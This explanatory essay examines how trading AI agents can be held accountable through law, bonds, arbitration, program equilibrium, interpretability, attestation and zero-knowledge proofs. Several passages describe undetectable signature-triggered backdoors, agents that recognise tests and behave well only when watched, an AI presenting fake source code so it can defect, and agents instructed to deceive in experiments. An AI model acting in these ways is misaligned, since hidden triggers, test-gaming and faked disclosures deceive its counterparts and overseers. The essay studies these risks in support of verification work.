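*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2024) makes the best case for giving legal rights to advanced AIs that have their own goals. If humans can switch off or retrain such an AI whenever they like, it has little to gain from restraint. Each side then has a reason to disable the other first, as in the prisoner's dilemma. The paper argues that the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for injuries would let humans and AIs trade repeatedly, so both would have something to lose from conflict. The economist Robin Hanson similarly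 argues that people should rely more on sharing laws with AIs than on sharing values.

An AI can spend or move its assets before a court reaches them. It might also copy itself and leave the debts with the original. Human owners could misuse an AI's separate legal status by taking the profits out of an AI company and letting it go bankrupt when customers sue. Ordinary companies already pose this problem, and the law partly deals with it by requiring some of them to hold capital or insurance. Those remedies could apply to AIs too, though they would be harder to enforce against an AI that can set up a new company every minute.

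More fundamentally, legal ownership doesn't make an AI value what it owns. The proposal therefore suits an AI with stable, long-term goals much better than a present-day translation agent, whose behaviour may not respond to its bank balance.

### Training agents to obey the law

A sanction is unnecessary if the agent won't break the rule. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should design agents to refuse to break the law, even when a principal orders them to. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents loyal only to their principals. A human employee may refuse to shred evidence for fear of prison, but an AI has no such fear unless someone has built in an equivalent. The proposal doesn't require legal personality, because the law could impose duties on agents without giving them rights.

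Unlike a penalty, prevention doesn't depend on catching anyone. It could work against a principal who is bankrupt, anonymous or beyond the reach of any court. It would also help when a breach is hard to detect, which is when every kind of penalty is weakest.

The main objection is that nobody knows how to make training reliable enough. An agent might obey the law in tests but break it in an unfamiliar situation, or it might misread a vague statute. Agents that trade across borders also need to know whose law to follow. Competition is also a problem because a principal may prefer an agent that bends the rules, so the law might have to require developers to build agents that obey them.

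Obeying the criminal law wouldn't settle most commercial disputes either. A careless translation, for example, is usually a breach of contract but not a crime. The agent would also have to treat its contracts as binding, and the importer would still need a remedy for honest mistakes.

### What the law already says

In the United States, two agents can already make a valid contract. The law firm Proskauer identifies the federal E-SIGN Act and the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which every state except New York has adopted, as part of the legal framework. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* explains that under UETA, agents can bind the parties they act for even if no human reviews the deal. The law treats the agents as tools, so the contract is between the importer and the translation firm.

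UETA also lets individuals cancel some mistaken transactions if the agent they dealt with gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. Companies can't remove this right in the small print, according to Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025). The importer is a company, so it couldn't rely on this rule.

UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on international trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. A model law is a template that binds nobody until a country enacts it.

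The harder legal question is what the principal agreed to. Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent* observes that contract law developed around acts such as reading, clicking and checking out, which an agent spreads over many steps. The importer may have told its agent only to "get this translated cheaply", but the agent accepted a clause limiting the translation firm's liability to $60.

Courts have already ruled on trades made by simpler software. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a trading program sold cryptocurrency to other users of an exchange at about 250 times the market price after a fault in the exchange's systems. The exchange cancelled the trades, but Singapore's highest court held that the contracts were valid. To decide whether anyone had knowingly exploited a mistake, the court looked at what the programmer had known when writing the program. This method suits a program that follows fixed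 instructions, but it is much less useful for a language model, because no programmer chose how the model would respond to a particular offer.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal made the airline compensate a passenger after its website's chatbot gave him wrong information about a refund. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

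As of October 2025, courts had not applied the ordinary law of agency to autonomous AI systems, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025). In the best-known recent dispute, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over a shopping agent that entered customers' Amazon accounts with the customers' permission but not Amazon's. A federal judge sided with Amazon in a preliminary ruling in March 2026, and Perplexity appealed. As a result, according to Mondaq's *AI Agents Are Starting to Act Inside the Transaction*, "the merchant's prohibition wins" if a user allows an agent in and the merchant forbids it.

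### The Legal Context Protocol

A court also needs to know what the agents agreed to. People leave drafts and emails, but two agents may each keep a different record or none. The American Arbitration Association, which runs private arbitration for businesses, and the technology company Integra Ledger launched the Legal Context Protocol in 2026 to provide a common record. The association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* describes how it works.

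Before paying, the importer's agent downloads the terms of the deal, calculates their fingerprint and checks that it matches the one the translation agent quoted. If the agent accepts the terms, the payment record includes the fingerprint, and both sides keep a copy of the text. In a later dispute, either side can produce its copy and recalculate the fingerprint. If it matches the one in the payment record, nobody has altered the terms.

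The terms can also name the governing law and a way of settling disputes. The Legal Context Protocol's *Level 4*, an early draft, has fields for the dispute method, the jurisdiction, a contact address and a catalogue of dispute services that agents can browse. An agent could therefore refuse any deal that lacks an arbitration clause, or file a complaint within seconds of finding a fault. The AAA's chief executive, Bridget McCormack, wants dispute resolution "delivered at machine speed", as Biometric Update's *'Age of agentics' prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability* reports.

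The protocol doesn't hold money, judge the translation or identify the firm behind an agent, and the AAA acknowledges that the protocol doesn't make an agreement enforceable. An arbitrator can order the translation firm to pay but can't seize its bank account. If the firm refuses, the importer has to ask an ordinary court to enforce the award. Courts also decide whether the parties validly agreed to arbitrate and whether the arbitration was fair. The AAA earns fees from arbitration, so it has an interest in promoting this model, but its account is more credible because it describes what the protocol can't do.

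### When the translator vanishes

Suppose the importer pays $60 for a translation that omits one clause, which charges 2% per week for late payment. The importer pays a $50,000 invoice five weeks late and owes the supplier an extra $5,000. By the time the importer discovers the omission, the translation agent no longer exists.

| Step | The translation firm is on record | Only the agent's key is on record |
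|---|---|---|
| Find the defendant | The firm still owes any damages after deleting its agent | The importer can identify an account but no person |
| Prove the terms | The importer produces the text that matches the recorded fingerprint | The same |
| Prove the fault | A Korean reader compares the two documents | The same |
| Get a decision | A court or arbitrator hears both sides | An arbitrator may rule against the account, but a court may have nobody to summon |
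| Collect | A court can order payment and seize the firm's assets | The importer can collect only from money still locked up |

Having an accountable firm to pursue doesn't guarantee full recovery. The firm may have limited its liability in its terms, or may argue that it couldn't have foreseen a $5,000 loss from a $60 job. If it is in another country, the cost of pursuing it could exceed the claim. Arbitration is useful for larger claims because more than 170 countries have joined the New York Convention, a treaty under which their courts enforce foreign arbitration awards.

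Escrow offers limited protection here. The evaluator probably approved the translation months earlier, and under ERC-8183 that decision is final. Even a rejection would have returned only the $60. A $5,000 bond would cover the loss, but if tying up money costs 12% a year, holding the bond for three months costs $150, more than the price of the job.

The translation firm could use one bond to cover many jobs, since most of them will go well. But a shared bond protects customers least when many jobs fail together. That could happen here because the firm's 300 instances run on the same weights and may all omit the same kind of clause. If 300 customers then claim at once, a $5,000 bond pays each of them less than $17.

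The method of payment can matter as much as the contract. Fisher and McCormack point out that card and bank payments can be traced to institutions that have checked their customers' identities, whereas a payment between cryptocurrency wallets may not be traceable to anyone. A marketplace can partly make up for this by checking its sellers' identities and delaying their payouts. Reid and colleagues call such an arrangement federated governance, in which several organisations accept common rules in a shared environment. They contrast it with open environments, where no central authority can impose rules.

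If the vanished agent was an AI with its own goals, there was never a firm for the importer to find. The importer would be in the position shown in the table's right-hand column and would have to decide before the deal how much unsecured risk to accept.

### When the judges are also AIs

Human judges are too slow and expensive for most $60 disputes. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) already has an AI arbitrator. Akin's *International Arbitration* (2026) describes it as limited to two-party construction cases decided on documents alone. The AAA has said that a human arbitrator reviews the AI's draft before issuing the award. Its technology chief, Didia, told an UNCITRAL audience that "The goal is not to automate justice" (*Practical Exposure to AI*, 2026).

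Other developers want disputes decided without a human. Forkast reports on "Internet Court", a cryptocurrency-based system in which 1,001 AI validators settle a case for $0.85 to $1.45, which makes even a $60 claim worth bringing.

A panel of 1,001 validators would be equivalent to only about 1.8 independent judges if their errors had the average correlation of 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues found among three leading models (1,001 / (1 + 1,000 × 0.56)). The actual correlation in Internet Court could be higher or lower, but adding more copies of the same few models won't help much. Similar judges could also share a consistent bias, such as favoring the writing style of agents built on their own model.

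Judges can also be bribed. In the law merchant model, they stay honest because their future fees are worth more than a bribe. A panel that charges $1 per case would need about 10,000 future cases to match a bribe of $10,000, even if it had no costs. Spreading the decision over 1,001 validators makes bribery harder only if different people control them, because one operator who runs 600 validators can sell the verdict alone.

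Whoever controls the money still has to act on the verdict. AI judges can settle a dispute over funds in a smart contract without anyone's help, because the program carries out their decision. But to collect $5,000 from the translation firm's bank account, the importer needs a bank or a court to cooperate, and it is unsettled whether courts will enforce an award that no human has reviewed. A group of AIs without access to courts could still exclude agents that refuse to pay, as the merchants did in the model, provided the excluded agents couldn't return under new names.

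## Transparency: whether one AI can read another's intentions

Courts, bonds and exclusion all punish an agent after it cheats. The importer's purchasing agent wouldn't need any of them if it could see in advance that the translation agent would work carefully. People can't check each other's intentions this way because they can't read minds. But an AI agent is software, which anyone with a copy can examine. *Proof of Collusion*, a speculative forum note, argues that even AIs with different designs and goals could therefore cooperate, provided each had access to the other's code and the code was trustworthy and easy to understand.

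Mathematicians have shown how this can work for short programs. Agents built on neural networks are much harder to read.

### A program that cooperates only with its copy

In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program, and each program can read the other's code before it chooses. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes his solution, in which both players submit the same program. It cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise.

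Suppose the importer and the translation firm both submit this program. The two files match, so both sides cooperate and get 2 each. If the translation firm submits anything else, the importer's program finds a mismatch and withholds payment, and the firm gets 1 at best. Neither side gains by changing only its own program. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium.

The program only compares two files, so it doesn't have to understand the other side's code, but this also makes it fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that a tiny irrelevant change, such as an added comment, makes the program defect. If two firms wrote their own software, their programs would never match. The firms could agree to use one shared file, but that file would still defect against a third firm's equally honest program.

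### Programs that look for a proof

A better program would base its choice on what the other program does rather than how its code is written. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) uses formal logic to do this. Its program FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, then cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. If the proof system never proves anything false, no program can cheat FairBot, because FairBot cooperates only when the other program is certain to cooperate too.

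When FairBot meets another FairBot, both cooperate. This is less obvious, because each needs a proof about the other, which depends on what the other can prove about the first. One might expect both to find no proof and defect. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) gives the argument for why they cooperate. Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot.

1. If a proof of P exists, FairBot finds it and cooperates, which makes P true. The proof system can establish this from FairBot's definition alone.
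2. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, says that if a system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can also prove P.
3. A proof of P therefore exists, so both programs find it and cooperate.

Real programs can't search for proofs for ever, so a version called DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation") stops after trying every proof up to a set length. It still cooperates with itself if the limit is high enough.

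Other reasonable-looking programs fail, including CUPOD, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection". Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, settled what happens when CUPOD meets DUPOC. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, so the two must choose opposite actions. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects, and it exploits CUPOD's cooperation. Two copies of CUPOD defect against each other, by the same argument from Löb's theorem with the actions swapped.

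### Programs that simulate each other

Oesterheld's program uses simulation instead of proofs. With a small probability ε, say 5%, it cooperates outright. Otherwise it simulates the other program's response to it and copies that response.

If both sides use this program, the first may simulate the second, which may simulate the first, and so on. At each level there is a 5% chance that the chain ends with a program that cooperates outright, so the chain has 1 / 0.05 = 20 levels on average. The last program cooperates, and each program above it copies the one below, so they all cooperate. A firm that submits a program that always defects has a 5% chance of getting 3 and otherwise gets 1. Its average is 1.1, well below the 2 it would get by cooperating.

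| Program | Against its exact copy | Against the same program with a comment added | Against a program that always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-copy program | cooperates | defects | defects |
| DUPOC, with a high enough limit | cooperates | cooperates | defects |
| Simulating program, ε = 5% | cooperates | cooperates | defects 95% of the time |

The simulating program doesn't work well with more than two players. With three, each program would have to simulate two others, and each of those would simulate two more. Every run would start 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 further runs on average, so the simulations might never end. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) attributes the problem to this kind of endless recursion.

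### A game between two different programs

Suppose the purchasing agent runs DUPOC and the translation agent runs the simulating program. The two have little in common, but *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) proves that they cooperate:

1. The translation agent either works carefully outright or copies what the purchasing agent does in the simulation. Therefore, if the purchasing agent pays, the translation agent works carefully.
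2. If there is a proof that the translation agent works carefully, the purchasing agent finds it and pays.
3. Together, these mean that if there is a proof that the translation agent works carefully, it does work carefully.
4. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof.
5. The purchasing agent finds the proof and pays.
6. The translation agent draws a random number. In 5% of cases it works carefully outright. In the other 95%, it simulates the purchasing agent, sees it pay, and works carefully.

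Each side gets 2, with no court, no reputation and no second deal in prospect.

A small change to one program can break this cooperation. Suppose the importer uses a stricter program, which also demands proof that the other side would defect against a program that always defects. The translation agent's simulating program cooperates with an always-defecting program 5% of the time. If the importer's program requires 99% certainty of defection, it refuses to pay, and the translation agent, copying the result of its simulation, works carelessly 95% of the time. Both firms were willing to cooperate, but they failed to because their programs used different tests of a trustworthy partner.

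### Knowing only part of the other program

In practice, an agent might know only that its counterpart behaves like certain other agents or shares some of their code. Duclaux and colleagues simulated this with eight simple programs. They varied how much each program learned about its opponent's identity, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything), and how confident it had to be before cooperating.

When programs had to be 80% sure that the other program was one they would cooperate with, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it as higher-earning programs spread. Programs that needed only 50% confidence could cooperate at 0.14 when the clues concerned behaviour, and at 0.07 when they concerned code. Programs that needed 100% confidence could cooperate only at full transparency.

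The simulation suggests that agents can cooperate without knowing everything about each other, although the exact thresholds depend on the eight programs chosen. A program that acts on partial knowledge, however, loses DUPOC's guarantee against being cheated.

### What the importer would need

Three further things have to be true before any of this can help with the translation:

1. **The code shown is the code that runs.** In a comment on *Proof of Collusion*, Nisan Stiennon imagines an AI that writes DUPOC, presents it as its own source code, waits for the other side to cooperate, and defects. Special hardware can provide some evidence of what is running, but the code can't prove this by itself.
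2. **The code reveals what the agent will do.** This is easy for a program of four lines and may be impossible for a large model.
3. **Disclosure doesn't harm the owner.** If the translation agent's instructions show that it would accept $45, the importer won't offer $60. A rival could steal the weights, and an attacker could search them at leisure for ways to make the agent misbehave.

Cryptography might remove the third problem. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so the translation firm could in principle prove that its agent will work carefully while keeping its lowest price secret. But the firm would first have to find a proof of that claim, which is possible only if the second premise holds.

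### Reading a neural network

DUPOC's code is short, and every line means something to a reader. A single weight in a language model usually means nothing by itself.

An AI's intentions are hard to read from its weights, even with the full set. Similarly, if a bank could record every connection in a loan applicant's brain, the loan officer still couldn't tell from the record whether the applicant intends to repay, because nobody knows how to translate connections into intentions.

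The comparison is somewhat unfair to AI, since researchers can copy a model, ask it the same question a thousand times, or change one of its weights and observe the effect, none of which they can do with a loan applicant. However, an agent's behavior depends on what it reads during the job as well as on its weights.

Interpretability research tries to work out how the numbers inside a network produce its answers. Researchers can find internal patterns that correspond to particular concepts and trace some of the steps behind an answer. This can be useful evidence, but it is far from proof, because the steps they miss might be the ones that matter. Duclaux and colleagues, writing in late 2026, still describe the gap between their toy programs and large neural networks as unsolved, and they expect interpretability to help.

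### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Some flaws, such as backdoors, may be impossible to find by inspection. A backdoor is a hidden rule that changes a model's behaviour when its input contains a secret signal. For example, the translation agent might translate accurately but leave out penalty clauses whenever a document contains a certain pattern of punctuation.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that whoever trains a model can add a backdoor that outsiders can't find by testing. The method uses a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered model misbehaves only when its input carries a valid signature. A tester without the key has practically no chance of producing one, however many inputs they try.

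Someone with access to the weights might notice the part of the model that checks signatures. For certain training methods, however, the paper proves that even full access to the weights and training data doesn't help detect the tampering. The trainer uses the prescribed method and data, and tampers only with the random numbers the method needs.

These results assume, as is standard in cryptography, that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve. The second result applies to models much simpler than a language model, so it doesn't show that anyone could hide such a backdoor in the translation agent's weights. But it means the importer can't assume a thorough inspection would find every backdoor.

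### Whether more capable AIs could solve this

*Proof of Collusion* suggests a way that AIs much more capable than today's might verify each other's intentions. Each AI would analyse its own network and produce a formal proof that it will keep its side of the deal. It would then convert the proof into a form that the other side can check by sampling a few random bits, and use zero-knowledge methods to hide everything else. The note says that its arguments aren't watertight. Cryptographers already know how to do the later steps in principle, but producing the initial proof for a large model is far beyond current methods.

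Greater ability would also help an AI that has something to hide. The undetectable backdoors depend on problems that should remain hard even for a very intelligent reader, unless it finds a flaw in the cryptography. The note therefore suggests letting the other AI retrain the agent, which might remove a backdoor that nobody can find, but a translation firm might not want a customer's agent to retrain the firm's own agent.

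An honest agent could instead make itself easier to read. For example, it could use a short program that anyone can check for one decision, and its neural network for everything else. This suits the importer better than the translation firm, because a few lines of code can guarantee payment on delivery, as escrow does, but can't guarantee a careful translation.

One reader of the note expects methods for verifying neural networks to arrive late, if at all, because the problem is extremely hard. The reader adds that people could use such methods too, which would make it much easier to check whether AI systems are safe.

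### Language models that read each other's code

Language models can read code without proving anything about it, much as a programmer does. Earlier software was poor at this. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code. The top three programs ignored that code and played randomly.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well language models predict what a program will do. They gave the models 239 human-written programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. To check whether the models relied on helpful names such as "TitForTat", the researchers also tested versions with the class names replaced and versions with every name scrambled. The table shows the percentage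 of correct answers.

| Model | Original names | Class names replaced | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6 | 88.0 | 84.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6 | 84.2 | 83.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning step by step | 86.3 | 87.6 | 81.7 |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1 | 85.1 | 83.8 |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7 | 80.1 | 73.9 |
| Mistral Small, answering directly | 40.2 | 47.3 | 41.5 |

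The models clearly understood much of the code, although programs that used randomness were harder to predict. Even the best model was wrong about one program in eight. These were ordinary programs from a public library, and their programmers had no reason to mislead a reader. A firm that wanted its agent to look honest could do much more to confuse a reader. Newer models may be better at reading code, and also at writing misleading code.

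In a second experiment, agents running on the model Kimi K2 wrote the programs themselves. In each of ten stages, two agents wrote Python programs that played ten rounds of a game. Each agent could see its opponent's program from the previous stage, and its own program could read the opponent's current code while playing. The researchers told one group of agents to maximise their payoff, another to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third to deceive where it helped. They ran each pairing ten times, in the prisoner's dilemma and in a game where players collect coloured coins on a grid and can hurt each other by taking the wrong colour.

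The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. They and the plain payoff maximisers took only moderate advantage of the cooperative agents. When the researchers simulated competition among the three types, the payoff maximisers took over in the coin game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones.

It isn't clear how much the visible code contributed. The programs read their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards, as the agents learned from earlier games. In the prisoner's dilemma, their programs became simpler and ended up close to tit-for-tat, which works without visible code. The main experiment also had no group that played with hidden code.

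### Reading plain-language strategies

Glass wrote nine strategies in ordinary English instead of code. In each round, one player, the dictator, either split a sum of 60 equally or kept all of it. Claude Opus 4.6 read both players' strategies and decided what the dictator's strategy required. Every strategy played both roles against every other and against itself, which gave 81 decisions.

The winning strategy, Mirror, shares only with strategies that would share with it. It scored 59.1, compared with 48.1 for always sharing and 40.4 for always taking. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 judged the same pairs and agreed with Opus on 79 and 78 of the 81 decisions, respectively, so the strategies were clear to models from two developers.

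Two copies of Mirror present the same puzzle as two FairBots, because "share if they would share with me" is consistent with both sharing and both taking. Claude, acting as judge, chose sharing. Glass attributes this choice to the judge rather than the strategies, so a different judge could in principle choose taking.

Being easy to understand mattered a great deal. Glass assumed that each extra unit of money is worth less than the one before, so receiving a share was worth about five times what giving one cost. A cooperative strategy that others mistook for a selfish one would therefore lose heavily.

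Strategies could conflict even when each could read the other clearly. One took from anyone who was generous to cheats, and another took from anyone who mistreated the generous. These two took from each other.

The judge in this tournament always carried out the strategy as written, which leaves out the hardest part of the problem: a real translation agent can publish a statement of its principles and then ignore it.

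### Testing an agent instead of reading it

If the importer can't read the translation agent's intentions, it can test the agent with sample documents whose correct translations it already has. If the agent translates 300 samples without a fault, it is probably careless on fewer than 1% of such jobs, because an agent that was careless 1% of the time would have only about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing them all.

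This calculation assumes that the real job resembles the samples, but it might not. The real job may contain something that no sample did, or the agent may have much more to gain by cheating on it. Since the test, the agent may have read something that changes what it does, or its operator may have updated it. A backdoor would stay hidden unless a sample happened to contain the signal that triggers it.

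The agent may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Sample documents might look artificial, or arrive from a new account with no payment attached. An agent that responds to such clues can work carefully on every sample and still be careless on real jobs. It could learn to do this without planning to deceive anyone, if its training rewarded careful work mainly in situations that looked like tests.

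Duclaux and colleagues prove a general result for cases where each side can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other side but acts differently in the actual deal. If neither side picks its program at random, the only possible equilibrium outcomes are those of the ordinary game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. In their example, testing can deter cheating only if the agent can't tell the real deal from a test. Oesterheld's simulating program has the same weakness, since a program that detected it was in a simulation could cooperate there and defect in the actual deal.

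One remedy is for the importer to pay a Korean reader to check one real translation in ten, picked at random after delivery. The agent can't treat the checked jobs differently, because nobody has chosen them when it does the work. If careless work saves the firm $20 on a translation, a penalty above $200 removes the gain on average, assuming the reader always spots it. But someone still has to collect the penalty, and random checks are little use against an agent that behaves well for a year and then cheats once on a very large deal.

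### How people judge character

People face the same problem when they interview job applicants, who behave well because they are being judged. LaVictoire, who co-wrote the 2014 work on FairBot, announced it on the forum LessWrong, where a reader asked about its practical implications. One person replied that they were probably small, because people mostly cooperate with relatives, people they meet repeatedly and people whose reputation they know, and rarely meet a stranger whose source code they can read.

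People judge each other's intentions partly through shared psychology, which lets a lender guess what would tempt a borrower. An AI agent can write as if it had familiar feelings, but this is weak evidence that it will act as a person with those feelings would. A model may also be wrong to judge another model by itself. In one case, models cooperated because they overestimated how similar they were.

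People also look for signals that would be expensive to fake. A merchant who built a warehouse in a foreign port showed that he meant to stay, since a swindler would lose the building when he fled. A language model can write a warm, sincere-sounding message as easily as any other, so such a message signals very little. The firm behind the agent can send a stronger signal by posting a bond or paying for an independent inspection.

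Long acquaintance may be the most reliable of the three. Over the years, people see how a friend treats waiters, handles money troubles and behaves when nobody important is watching, which no interview would cover. They can also expect the friend to be much the same person next year, whereas an AI agent may change overnight if the firm that runs it replaces its model.

Software can be copied and tested in ways that people can't. If the translation firm provides a copy of its agent, the importer can quickly test the copy on ten thousand invented deals, including some that would tempt it to cheat. The importer would then know far more about the copy than an employer knows about a job applicant, but it would still need evidence that the same agent will translate the contract.

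## Proof of which system is running and what it did

Even if a copy of the translation agent has passed thousands of tests, the importer needs evidence for four separate claims before it can rely on the translation it receives. A firm that advertises a "verified" agent may have established only one of them.

| Claim | What can support it |
|---|---|
| This message came from this key | a digital signature |
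| This key belongs to this operator | a certificate from someone who checked the operator's identity |
| This model produced this output | attestation or a cryptographic proof, or more weakly a statistical check |
| The output is good | tests, a track record, or a Korean reader |

### Signatures and certificates

A digital signature uses a pair of linked numbers, a private key and a public key. The translation agent keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Its software calculates a signature from the message and the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. The check fails if even one character of the message changes, so nobody can later pass off a signed price of $60 as $600.

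*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a valid signature doesn't show who was operating the agent or what code was running, so an intruder who copies the key can sign as the agent.

ERC-8004 doesn't by itself link the key to the firm. A certificate authority can do this by checking the firm's registration documents and signing a certificate that says the public key belongs to the firm. Web browsers use similar certificates to check that they have reached the right website.

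### Attestation

Attestation is signed evidence from hardware about which software it is running. It uses an enclave, a protected part of a computer that even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) sets out the usual procedure, which would work as follows for the translation:

1. The firm loads the agent's software and weights into the enclave, and the hardware calculates a fingerprint of them.
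2. The importer's agent sends a random number that it has never used before.
3. The chip signs the fingerprint and the random number, using a key that traces back to a secret its manufacturer built in.
4. The importer's agent checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip, that the random number is the one it sent, and that the fingerprint matches an approved value.

The random number stops the firm from reusing an old report. If every check succeeds, the importer's agent can send the contract encrypted so that only the enclave can read it.

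Somebody has to approve the fingerprint, which is difficult when the agent is a trade secret. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) avoids this problem by wrapping the secret agent in a publicly known program that passes every request and answer through a safety filter. The attestation covers the wrapper and the particular answer, so a customer can confirm, without seeing the agent, that the filter ran. It doesn't show whether the filter would catch a careless translation.

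An approved fingerprint can also mislead. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) gives the example of an enclave whose administrator can still log in and change the code after the chip has signed its report. The importer would then hold a genuine report about software that is no longer running. Whoever approves the fingerprint has to inspect everything inside the enclave, including the operating system, for such openings.

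Attestation adds little computing overhead. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran a small Llama model with and without an enclave. The enclave reduced total output by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests, but by about 15% with one request at a time.

In return, the importer has to trust the chip maker and the physical security of the machine. Published research has broken both kinds of protection. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two practical attacks from 2025 that extract an enclave's secrets with a device installed inside the computer, and calls waiting for robust hardware fixes unrealistic. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack, requiring no physical access, that extracted the secret behind the signing keys of one generation of AMD processors. Someone with such a secret can sign a convincing report about software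 that isn't running.

The need for physical access protects the importer less if the translation firm owns the machine, because the firm the importer wants to check can then open the case. The importer would be safer if the firm rented the machine from a large cloud company with no stake in the deal.

### Proving the computation

A zero-knowledge proof can show which model produced an answer without relying on trusted hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them. With each answer, it supplies a proof that the committed weights produce that answer from the customer's input. The customer can check the proof without learning the weights.

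Checking a computation can take much less work than doing it. Running a neural network mostly involves multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, A and B, takes a billion multiplications by the ordinary method. To check a claimed result C, a verifier can pick a random column of numbers r and compare A × (B × r) with C × r. This takes three million multiplications, and a wrong C will almost never pass if the verifier draws the numbers in r from a large enough range. Proof systems for language models use more elaborate random checks, which work even when the verifier doesn't have the weights.

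Producing the proof is the slow part. *DiFR* (2025) reports that the 2024 system zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. Proving has since become much faster. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype described in Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a rival system, also called Sable. The table compares them, measuring text in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

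| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
| Longest text handled | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Proving speed on one graphics processor | about 110 tokens per second | about 44 tokens per second |
| Cost compared with simply running the model | 72–94 times the processor time | 41–50 times the time |
| Size of a proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
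| Time to check a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads | 19 seconds on one processor core |
| Keeps the weights secret | yes | no |
| Covers random word choice | no | yes |

The cost ratios use different baselines, so they don't show that Sable is cheaper to run. Each Sable proof reveals a little about the model's weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would give away a secret model, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights but not the architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that the time taken to generate a proof might leak information about the weights.

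The importer's contract and its translation might come to 40,000 tokens, more than either system has handled in one piece. If the job were split into ten pieces, the proofs would cost about 64 cents, at Solberg's estimate of 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. That is affordable on a $60 job, but the model would translate each piece without seeing the others, so it might translate a defined term differently from one piece to the next.

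Both systems also require a change to the model. The same model can give different answers to the same question because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and the order of the calculations. A proof needs an exact calculation, so the firm has to run a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picked the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a sample of text. Whole-number versions of two related models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of knowledge and mathematics, so most of the differences are probably harmless.

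It also matters exactly what a proof claims. According to Solberg, FlashProve normally proves only the next token after a given text, and a reply that someone has cut short still passes as a shorter reply. A translation missing its last page could therefore come with a valid proof. Solberg built the competing system, but others can check this claim against FlashProve's published code.

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) argues that zero-knowledge auditing moves trust rather than removing it. The customer no longer has to trust the provider's honesty, but has to trust the cryptography and the link between the proof and the real system. The FlashProve team verified its protocol with a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical arguments, but Help Net Security reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the verified protocol and the running code all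 match.

### Proving the software around the model

An agent is more than its model, and some systems prove what the surrounding software did. Lin and colleagues designed one called BAID, short for Binding Agent ID. It proves three things:

- **The operator.** A face captured by the camera matches the registered owner's.
- **The configuration.** The agent's settings match a fingerprint recorded on a blockchain.
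- **The steps taken.** The registered code processed each message and tool result in the recorded order.

The language model runs on a remote service. BAID proves that a reply came from that service's server, but not which weights produced it. The proof for the face check compares two lists of numbers that describe faces, so it doesn't by itself show that a live person was in front of the camera.

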